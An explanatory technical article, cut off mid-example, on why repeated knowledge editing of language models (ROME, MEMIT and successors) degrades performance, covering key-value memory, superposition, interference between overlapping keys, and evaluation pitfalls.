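# Why repeated model editing degrades performance: feature superposition and mechanisms of decline

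## How a fact is edited into a language model, and what superposition means

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is a group of techniques for changing single facts in a trained language model. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and it learns many facts in the process. Some are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as when a company changes its chief executive. Retraining the model from scratch would correct them but is extremely expensive. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on the corrected sentences, is cheaper but can change unrelated behavior in ways that are hard to predict, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. An editing method instead computes a small change to a few of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One such change usually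 does little damage, but hundreds or thousands in a row can ruin the model. The main explanations of that decline start from how an edit changes the weights.

Editing methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit request keeps the subject and relation but names a new object, such as Paris. In single editing, the experimenter applies one request to a fresh copy of the model, tests the result and discards the copy. Batch editing solves for many requests together and changes the weights once. Sequential editing applies edits or batches one after another to the same model, so each starts from the weights the last one left: Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + ΔWₙ, where W₀ is the original matrix and ΔWₙ is the n-th change. This is the case that matters for a deployed model, since corrections keep arriving. Experiments differ widely in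 how many edits they apply at each step. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, make 10,000 edits in batches of 100, while Liu and colleagues apply about 20,000 requests one at a time.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) groups editing methods by whether they change the model's original weights. Parameter-preserving methods leave those weights alone and store edits in added memory or modules. Among the methods that modify the weights, some train an auxiliary network to propose each change, while locate-then-edit methods pick a layer and solve for its new weights with a formula. Most of the theory of why editing fails concerns locate-then-edit methods, because researchers can analyze the formula.

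### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. A feed-forward module, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. It uses one matrix to expand the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original length. The layer adds this result to the token's vector.

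Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observed that feed-forward modules hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed reading them as a memory in which each neuron of the expanded layer is one cell. A neuron's weights in the first matrix form a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its weights in the second form a value, which the module adds to its output in proportion to the match. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in layer 13 responded to passages ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. But the average key had 3.6 patterns, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50%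 of the 4,096 cells in a layer, so we shouldn't assume that each fact has its own cell. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer this way, neuron by neuron.

Locate-then-edit methods use "key" and "value" differently. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), defines the key as the entire vector that enters the second matrix and the value as the entire vector that comes out. The second matrix, W, then acts as a linear associative memory, a term from older literature. If the keys of all stored facts are the columns of a matrix K and their values are the columns of V, then W is the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V. W can return every value exactly if no key is a linear combination of the others. When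 there are more keys than dimensions, W generally can't do this and can only keep the total squared error small.

### One edit, step by step

To edit a fact, a method first needs to find where in the model to write, which Meng and colleagues do by causal tracing. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then run it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which tends to make it get the answer wrong. They then repeat the noisy run while restoring one internal vector to its value from the first run. For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward modules of the middle layers contributed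 far more than attention did (peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points). Individual facts can differ from these averages. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editor first feeds it a set of short random openings, each followed by "Space Needle". For each one, the editor records the vector that enters the second matrix of the chosen layer (layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL) at the last token of the name. The average of these vectors is the key k. The random openings make the key less dependent on the text before the name, and leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

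Next, the editor finds the target value v, the output that would make the model answer "Paris". It uses gradient descent, the trial-and-correction procedure that also trains networks, but adjusts only this one output vector and leaves all weights unchanged. One term in the objective raises the probability of "Paris" after the prompt. A second term keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

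What remains is to change W so that k yields v. ROME does this in one stroke:

W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where δ = v − Wk.

W is the matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it. The vector δ is the value shift, which is the value the edit should produce for k minus the value W produces. C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, and it shows which directions keys commonly take. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 vectors that they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. The numerator is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, and the edit changes each output only by some multiple of δ. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W′k = Wk + δ = v.

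A small example shows what C⁻¹ does. Suppose keys had only two entries, and C had 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the second hardly at all. If the edited key is (1, 1), then (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. Another key (1, 0), which lies along the first direction, receives about 1% of δ as a side effect, whereas without C it would have received half. The key (0, 1), which lies along the second, receives 99%. The formula therefore puts most of the disturbance in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. These percentages are values of the overlap coefficient p, which is central to the theory of interference between facts.

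The derivation is a standard least-squares argument. It assumes that W is already the best fit for the old keys and values, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement W′k = v through a Lagrange multiplier Λ (a vector) changes this condition to W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ as the change in W. The requirement W′k = v then gives Λ = δ/(kᵀC⁻¹k). C can be either a sum or an average over keys, because its scale cancels.

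The assumption that pretraining leaves W at the best fit is hard to verify, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula by finding the W′ that maps k to v while minimizing the mean squared change in the matrix's outputs on ordinary text. Either derivation protects those outputs only on average, so no particular fact is guaranteed to be preserved.

The edit also doesn't cover everything the original sentence implies. ROME changes what the model predicts after "Space Needle", but changing its answer to a question about landmarks in Paris would take a separate edit.

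### Many edits at once: MEMIT

ROME handles one fact per update. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands, and it gives up the exact requirement to do so. In place of "k must yield v" it minimizes a sum of two squared errors:

Σ over old facts ‖W′kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ over new facts ‖W′kⱼ − vⱼ‖².

Gupta and colleagues call the two parts preservation and memorization. The solution is

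W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are their value shifts, and C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The scale no longer cancels, and the number λ, typically about 15,000, decides how much the old facts count against the new ones. For one edit in one layer the result is ROME's update shrunk by the factor s/(1 + s), with s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A larger λ makes s smaller, and the edit stops further short of its target.

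MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, on the reasoning that smaller changes to the weights are safer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each new fact, it uses gradient descent to find the vector that the network should carry at the end of layer 8. Working upward, it assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 takes the remainder. It recomputes the keys and the gap after each layer, because changing one layer alters the input to all those above it.

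When edits are few, the hard constraint helps ROME's edits carry over to rephrased questions somewhat better than MEMIT's, but it also does slightly more damage to neighboring facts. Both forms remain in use. Gupta and colleagues test EMMET, a batched version of ROME, alongside MEMIT, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts MEMIT's update to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

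### How researchers score an edit

Edit success, or efficacy, is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is whether it also gives that answer to paraphrases of the prompt. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is whether related, unedited facts stay the same. For example, if an edit turns Michael Jordan into a baseball player, the model should answer "baseball" when asked "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" but still answer "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant. General ability is performance on tasks unrelated to the edits. Researchers usually measure it with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, or GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. A model has collapsed when its general ability falls to about chance level.

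Two datasets supply most of the edits. CounterFact, which was released with ROME, has 21,919 records. Each contains a false fact to which the unedited model assigns a low probability, two paraphrases, and about ten neighborhood prompts on subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbors might include the Louvre. ZsRE is an older question-answering dataset in which the edits are typically true facts, each with a paraphrase and one unrelated question. ZsRE is a coarse test of locality because the unrelated question comes from another record chosen at random, while damage is most likely among close neighbors, as Meng and colleagues point out.

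On single edits, ROME does very well by these measures. Across 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, it scored 100.0 for edit success, 96.4 for generalization and 75.4 for locality, compared with the unedited model's 78.1 for locality. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They judged ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, a difference in fluency that the automatic measure had not shown.

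The two datasets also measure success differently. In ZsRE, an answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction. In CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, however unlikely both have become. A model that outputs noise will therefore pass about half the time. The table shows the effect for GPT-J after 10,000 ROME edits (Meng and colleagues) and for Llama-3-8B after a long run of single MEMIT edits (Liu and colleagues).

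| Model | CounterFact: success / generalization / locality | ZsRE: success / generalization / locality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 |
| GPT-J after ROME | 50.2 / 50.4 / 50.2 | 21.0 / 19.6 / 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 7.2 / 9.4 / 89.8 | 36.1 / 35.1 / 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B after MEMIT | 51.0 / 51.0 / 49.1 | 1.0 / 0.2 / 0.2 |

On CounterFact, the ruined models look like half-successful edits. The usual summary score, the harmonic mean of success, generalization and locality, even rises from 22.4 to 50.3 for GPT-J. ZsRE shows the damage more clearly, though unevenly, since GPT-J still produces a fifth of its edited answers while getting almost every unrelated question wrong. In the CounterFact results, success and generalization are nearly equal, and success and locality add up to about 100. We would expect this if the model's preference between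 the two objects no longer depended on the prompt, because it would then favor the new object for the edited subject and all its neighbors alike. A CounterFact score near 50 is therefore not enough to show partial success without a second measurement.

A high edit success score doesn't guarantee that a model can still generate text well. After 10,000 edits by fine-tuning, GPT-J scored 99.4 for edit success on CounterFact, but the entropy of its text fell from 622 to 294. Entropy drops when a model repeats itself, and Meng and colleagues describe this result as a complete failure of generation.

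### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

One proposed cause of the decline is how a network fits its knowledge into a limited number of dimensions. In interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal activity represents, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature without firmly committing to any, but assumes that each feature has a direction. A layer's activity is then a sum of arrows, one for each feature present, and each arrow's length gives the feature's strength.

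The activity of a layer with three neurons is a point in three-dimensional space. If each feature is represented by an arrow in that space, three features fit without conflict, one along each axis. Hu and colleagues illustrate a layer of this size with six features, whose arrows cannot all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement points them at six corners of an icosahedron, one from each opposite pair, and the lines through any two of them cross at about 63 degrees. The overlap of two arrows of length one is their inner product, which is zero when they are perpendicular and one when they coincide. Here it is 0.45 in size for every pair, so measuring the activity along one feature's arrow also picks up 45% of the strength of any other feature that is present.

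No arrangement of six arrows can improve on that worst case. In general, the largest overlap among N directions in m dimensions is at least √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))). This is the Welch bound, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reviews. For N = 6 and m = 3, the bound is √(1/5), or about 0.45. For 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, also two per dimension, it is only about 0.01. High-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, which makes superposition useful in a large network.

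Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When most features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap only causes errors when overlapping features are present together, which seldom happens with rare features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

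*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover the value of each to within a chosen tolerance. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition and use a small example to show how much depends on the decoder. In the example, two on-or-off features are stored in one dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A decoder that can set negative numbers to zero recovers nearly all the variance of each feature when both are rare (about 99% if each is present 1% of the time). The best linear decoder recovers at most half. This matters for editing because the matrix that ROME and MEMIT change is linear, so it cannot filter out a small overlap before passing it on.

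*Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes that modifying one feature inevitably perturbs others. This unwanted effect is called interference, and in editing it means the change in one fact's value caused by editing another. Interference need not always harm the network. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on records of which words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and found that words that often occur together can have overlapping directions, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". Related words formed distinct clusters when 10,000 words shared 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but reappeared when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

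A polysemantic neuron is a neuron that responds to several unrelated features. Superposition was originally an explanation for such neurons. If two feature directions overlap, meaning their inner product is nonzero, at least one neuron must take part in both and is therefore polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic when no features overlap. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original code without loss. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for defining superposition in terms of directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already noted that a network may have as many features as dimensions in a basis that does not line up with its neurons.

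The side effects of an edit depend on directions in the space of keys rather than on individual neurons. When ROME edits a fact with key k, the effect on another key k′ depends on kᵀC⁻¹k′. Rotating the whole space of keys would change what every neuron responds to but leave this number unchanged. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore cannot determine how much an edit will disturb other facts.

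## What is lost as edits accumulate

As edits accumulate, a model can lose earlier edits, either going back to the old answer or giving a wrong one. It can also lose unrelated facts, general abilities such as answering exam questions or telling whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the ability to write fluent text. These losses can start at different times, and some editors cause one without the others, though a badly damaged model usually shows all four.

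The standard scores for locality, general ability and fluency don't measure whether a model retains its earlier edits. Checking each edit right after making it shows only that the newest edit worked, so a test for forgetting has to rerun the prompts from earlier edits. *EngramEdit* (2026), for example, describes runs of 5,000 edits in which every evaluation covers all the edits made so far.

### Gradual decline and sudden breaks

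Two groups reported the damage independently in January 2024. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and never editing the same subject twice. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded up to a certain point, which came after about 100 edits in one set and about 1,000 in another. Before that point, scores on neighboring facts were already falling steadily, the number of forgotten edits was slowly rising, and performance on four GLUE tasks was gradually declining. Tracking only the success of new edits would have missed this. Then the model suddenly forgot nearly all its earlier edits, its GLUE scores dropped to zero, and new edits began to fail.

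The ruined GPT-J's text also broke down into repetition. Given the start of a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show*, the model wrote "CBS" dozens of times. For a sentence about the language of Kentucky, it repeated "Finnish".

MEMIT, applied one edit at a time, lasted longer, with the break coming after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J and about 4,000 in GPT-2 XL. It also lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME. Under MEMIT, GPT-J largely kept its GLUE performance while its scores on neighboring facts declined, whereas GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its break. With fine-tuning that limited the size of each change, new edits kept succeeding and there was no sudden break, but the model retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time.

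The breaks may not all have the same cause. With ROME, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli traced the break to a single edit that also ruined a fresh model. With MEMIT, the edit just before the break did no such harm when they applied it to a fresh model, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested general ability more broadly, using four editors, three models and eight tasks that included arithmetic, dialogue and summarization. Under repeated ROME edits, scores fluctuated but trended downward. A single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons associated with a fact, reduced the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. Damage also tended to grow with batch size, even when the editor changed the weights only once.

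Gu and colleagues concluded that editing changes the weights too much and overfits the model to the edited facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the entries of each update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. Keeping 40% of the entries preserved over 94% of edit success and generalization, and it protected performance on most of the general tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. They left open whether this would hold for more edits.

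A later test suggests that it doesn't always. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes edits that insert free-form text instead of single triples into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 100 such edits, the models edited with RECT and AnyEdit had near-zero accuracy on three GLUE tasks. Each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The near-zero scores suggest that the models had stopped giving either answer, in which case the test was also measuring a failure to produce usable text.

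### How far the limit has moved

Editors from 2025 and 2026 keep working through many more edits than earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits with an editor called ENCORE without loss of performance on downstream tasks. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports stable results for up to 15,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, made up to 2 million edits while maintaining high accuracy on them, though that accuracy doesn't by itself show that general ability survives at that scale.

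These records don't hold for every method or kind of knowledge. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. With existing methods, the model began to show significant loss of both general knowledge and earlier edits after 5,000 edits. *SAKE* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) edited what audio models know about sounds, such as which animal makes a sound. Most editors caused severe forgetting within sequences of ten edits.

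Real-world facts are also harder for editing methods than the standard datasets. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. In Llama-2-7b, ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, a parameter-preserving method that stores edits in separate copies of weight matrices, declined slowly instead of collapsing, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy on the new facts had fallen back to that of the unedited model.

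Retrieval stores the new facts as text and adds the closest matches to the prompt. It was nearly three times as accurate as the editors on the edited questions, but took up to twice as long to run. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that a simple retrieval system beat every parameter-editing method in every condition tested.

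But in the experiments by Thede and colleagues, retrieval also became less accurate on rephrased questions about older facts as the store grew, because irrelevant entries increasingly interfered. The weights had not changed, so damaged weights can't explain every decline over a long sequence of edits. Some of the decline can come from the difficulty of finding one fact among many similar ones.

### Whether the usual tests overstate success

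Many reported success rates come from tests that make the task easier than real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, QAEdit, from ordinary question-answering benchmarks and used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier studies had typically reported about 96% success for single edits, but six editing methods averaged 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the questions under normal conditions.

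Two features of the usual test, teacher forcing and truncation, account for most of the gap. Teacher forcing feeds the model the correct answer token by token and scores its prediction of each next token, so a mistake at the first token can't affect the rest of the answer. Truncation cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and hides whatever comes after it. One edited model, for example, correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics but then kept repeating the name.

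Truncating the output greatly raised the measured success rate. In Llama-3-8B, ROME's success on single edits was 95.4% when Yang and colleagues cut the output to the right length, and 47.8% when they let the model continue to a natural stopping point. For FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, it fell from 100% to 20.2%. Some of this drop may not be damage from editing, since a model without chat training often keeps writing after it has answered. Adding task instructions to the prompt, which helps the model stop, raised FT-M's score to 52.8%. But a user would see the extra text, so the lower figures are closer to what an edit achieves in practice.

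The stricter test gave much worse results after 1,000 sequential edits, with success averaging 9.3% across editors and three models. Most of that came from FT-M, which retained 23% to 53% of the edits, depending on the model, but had locality of 0.4% to 20%. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, had perfect locality and about 2% success. Averaging success and locality would hide that these two methods fail in opposite ways.

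Yang and colleagues also used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, retesting every earlier batch after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and then fell sharply, while new batches worked less and less well. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT did best when it made all of them in one batch, so repeated weight updates caused much of its decline. FT-M, by contrast, did best with one edit at a time.

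Later methods have improved on these results but still score far below the near-perfect results of the older tests. *EtCon* (2025) uses the stricter evaluation and reports averages of 44% to 57% for its own editor across three datasets and two models. In a run of 3,000 edits, FT-M's success fell from 16.6% to almost zero.

The wording of a test also affects whether an edit appears to have worked. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited facts using ZsRE questions, then tested the same facts with unfinished sentences. In about 70% of cases, a successful edit did not carry over to the unfinished sentence. One model gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth in response to a question, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. Low success on a reworded prompt may therefore mean that an edit never generalized. Showing that the edit was later lost requires a comparison with results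 from just after it was made.

### Damage that accuracy does not show

A model can pass standard tests, including MMLU, and still have lost something important. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, studied whether 1,000 edits change how a model resolves conflicts between its memory and a document in its prompt when the facts in question were never edited.

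For each unedited fact, Anand compared two answers, the one the model remembered before editing (y_mem) and a competing one (y_alt). The measure is the difference between their log probabilities, given a question q and a passage c:

M = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c).

A positive M means the model prefers the competing answer, and a larger absolute value means a stronger preference. Anand then set the sign so that a positive value always means the model prefers the answer in the passage. There were four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, one presented the competing answer as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain but false claim, and one backed it with an unsupported appeal to authority.

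Anand used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the main model and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for replication. The edits came from CounterFact, with ZsRE as a second dataset, and no test fact shared a subject with an edit. Of 500 candidate facts, Anand kept the 174 that unedited Qwen answered correctly and confidently under three different prompts (167 for Mistral). The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit (a related method that restricts the directions of each edit), and two settings of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. Anand chose the parameters for the gentle LoRA setting based only on edit success and locality.

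After 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA, Qwen's MMLU score was unchanged at 0.6275, but the standard deviation of its preferences on false passages fell by 36%. Before editing, the model strongly favored its memory on some facts and the passage on others. Afterwards, its preferences varied less from fact to fact. An average would understate this change because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

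A smaller spread isn't harmful in itself, so Anand also measured selective prediction, the practice of answering only when confident. The procedure ranks the model's decisions from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the top one, the top two, and so on up to all of them. The area under the resulting curve, or AURC, is low when the confident decisions are usually right. Suppose a model makes four decisions, two right and two wrong. If the right ones come first, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. The average rises to 0.79 if the wrong ones come first, although accuracy is 50% in both cases. Shrinking all preferences by the same factor would leave the ranking and the AURC unchanged, so a rise in AURC means the ranking has become worse.

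| Qwen after 1,000 edits | Rise in AURC | Spread (after ÷ before) | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0000 | 1.000 | 0.6275 | 9.80 |
| Random noise of matched norm | 0.0054 | 0.978 | 0.6250 | 9.90 |
| MEMIT | 0.1024 | 0.622 | 0.6050 | 11.49 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.1067 | 0.640 | 0.6275 | 28.96 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.1241 | 0.460 | 0.6100 | 39.23 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.1636 | 0.534 | 0.2750 | 30.70 |

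Anand added random noise to the same layers, scaled to match the size of the editor's changes. Gentle LoRA raised AURC about twenty times as much as this noise, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the harm. The harm also didn't depend on a shift toward one answer. Gentle LoRA made the model favor its memorized answer more, while MEMIT made it somewhat more likely to give the passage's answer, yet both raised AURC by about 0.10.

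Anand also added noise at five levels of severity to test whether general damage could explain the result. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 0.3725 but raised AURC by only 0.0876, less than either MEMIT or gentle LoRA. MEMIT is the more convincing case because it barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Gentle LoRA nearly tripled perplexity, and the strongest noise, which brought perplexity to 25.97, caused about four-fifths as much harm. Noise that did slightly more damage than MEMIT on both MMLU and perplexity still left the spread much wider than MEMIT did, by 0.366 on the scale in the table (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452).

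Another control used the same editing procedure but shuffled the targets, so that each fact was given another fact's target. With aggressive LoRA, 100 shuffled edits narrowed the spread as much as real edits did, so Anand treated the narrowing as a side effect of fine-tuning. The published list of checkpoints includes no shuffled run for gentle LoRA, so its result could have the same explanation. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled targets ruined the model, so the control was no longer useful.

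To see where the harm arose, Anand saved MEMIT's changes to five layers and added them back to the original model in different combinations. Adding any one layer's change left the spread almost the same, at 0.97 to 1.03 times its original value. Adding any four reduced it to between 0.79 and 0.85, and adding all five reduced it to 0.62. The harm thus depends on the layers in combination. But MEMIT divides each edit among these layers, so one layer's share may be too small to produce the edits.

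The problem also appeared when the model wrote answers using retrieved documents. Each question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document, a much harsher test than ordinary use. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after gentle LoRA.

AlphaEdit fails differently in the table. Its MMLU score of 0.2750 is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so its rise in AURC reflects a collapsed model. Three of the five model and method pairings that Anand counted fell to chance after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked unremarkable. Unlike the ruined models that score near 50% on CounterFact, these models still preferred the new answers when given the edited prompts.

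The collapse also depended on edit order and batch size, which studies often treat as minor details. When AlphaEdit applied the same 1,000 edits to Qwen in three different orders, the final MMLU scores were 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175. The score was 0.5750 with batches of 200 and 0.2275 with batches of 50. After 100 edits, there was almost no loss in any of these runs.

Some numbers in this single-author study are less certain than they look. Every MMLU score is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. If so, an unchanged score can't rule out a small loss. On Mistral, the rise in AURC after gentle LoRA varied from 0.0467 to 0.1493 with the order of the edits, so Anand claims only that the effect exists. The ZsRE test had just 66 facts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both use a second-moment matrix to protect existing knowledge. Anand estimated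 it from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, and the full sample might have reduced the damage.

Even with these limits, the results mean that an explanation of decline has to specify which loss it explains. If one edit leaks into the values of other facts, we would expect the model to lose earlier edits and neighboring facts. But leakage alone doesn't explain why a model would fail an exam while still giving every edited answer.

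## How editing one fact disturbs others: interference between overlapping keys

A ROME edit changes the output for its own key and for every key that overlaps with it. Hu and colleagues derived how these side effects add up over a long run of edits, using only the update formula and the assumption that the keys stay the same.

### Adding up the edits

Suppose an editor makes n ROME edits to the same matrix. Edit i has the key kᵢ and the value shift δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ. Each edit adds one rank-one matrix, so after n of them

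Wₙ = W₀ + Σᵢ δᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

Now take a fact that nobody has edited, with key kⱼ, and multiply both sides by that key. W₀kⱼ is the fact's original value. In every other term, the row (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ times the column kⱼ is a single number, so the term is a multiple of δᵢ. The fact's value has therefore moved by

Wₙkⱼ − W₀kⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

This p is the overlap coefficient. If p is 0.1, a tenth of the shift made for fact i also applies to fact j. If p is negative, fact j shifts in the opposite direction. An edited fact has p = 1 with itself, so it receives the whole shift.

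The matrix C⁻¹ in the formula has the effect of whitening the keys. Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2) stretches the directions that ordinary text rarely uses and shrinks the common ones, so that the second-moment matrix of the keys becomes the identity. p is the inner product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the edited one, so it is zero exactly when they are perpendicular. Its value also depends on which fact is edited. If B's whitened key is twice as long as A's, editing A leaks four times as large a fraction to B as editing B leaks to A, and p can exceed 1.

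The sum is shorter for edited facts. Right after edit j, the matrix returns exactly vⱼ for kⱼ, regardless of earlier edits. Only later edits can change that output, so its error after n edits is the same sum with i running from j + 1 to n. This sum has n − 1 terms for the first edit and none for the last, so the earliest edits have the largest errors, all else being equal. A late edit can still have a larger error than an early one if the next edit concerns a very similar subject.

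In some experiments, older edits fare worse than newer ones. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the earliest and latest quarters of a sequence of edits to a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. With three methods that fine-tune the weights, the model did considerably better on the latest quarter, while with the parameter-preserving WISE it did about equally badly on both. *MEMOIR* (2025) also describes earlier edits being gradually overwritten as an editor keeps updating the second feed-forward matrix. But this pattern is weak evidence for interference between overlapping keys in particular, because fine-tuning doesn't follow ROME's formula and almost any theory of forgetting would predict the same pattern.

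Earlier edits still affect later ones indirectly. If the first hundred edits have shifted fact 101 from its original value, edit 101 has to correct for that shift. Its δ then includes the correction, a fraction of which leaks into other facts.

The assumption of fixed keys is sound for ROME, which edits a single layer, because a matrix's inputs come from the layers below it and from attention, and the edit changes neither. The assumption fails for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change several layers. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which merges edits made by several parties, measures how far the key statistics drift when an editor edits five layers in turn. The drift averages 0.45 on its scale and is largest in the last layer, compared with 0.018 in a single-layer control.

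### Three keys in a plane

For example, suppose three keys of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each value is a single number. C, the sum of kkᵀ over the three keys, is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Whitening therefore rescales all directions equally, and p for any two different keys is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5.

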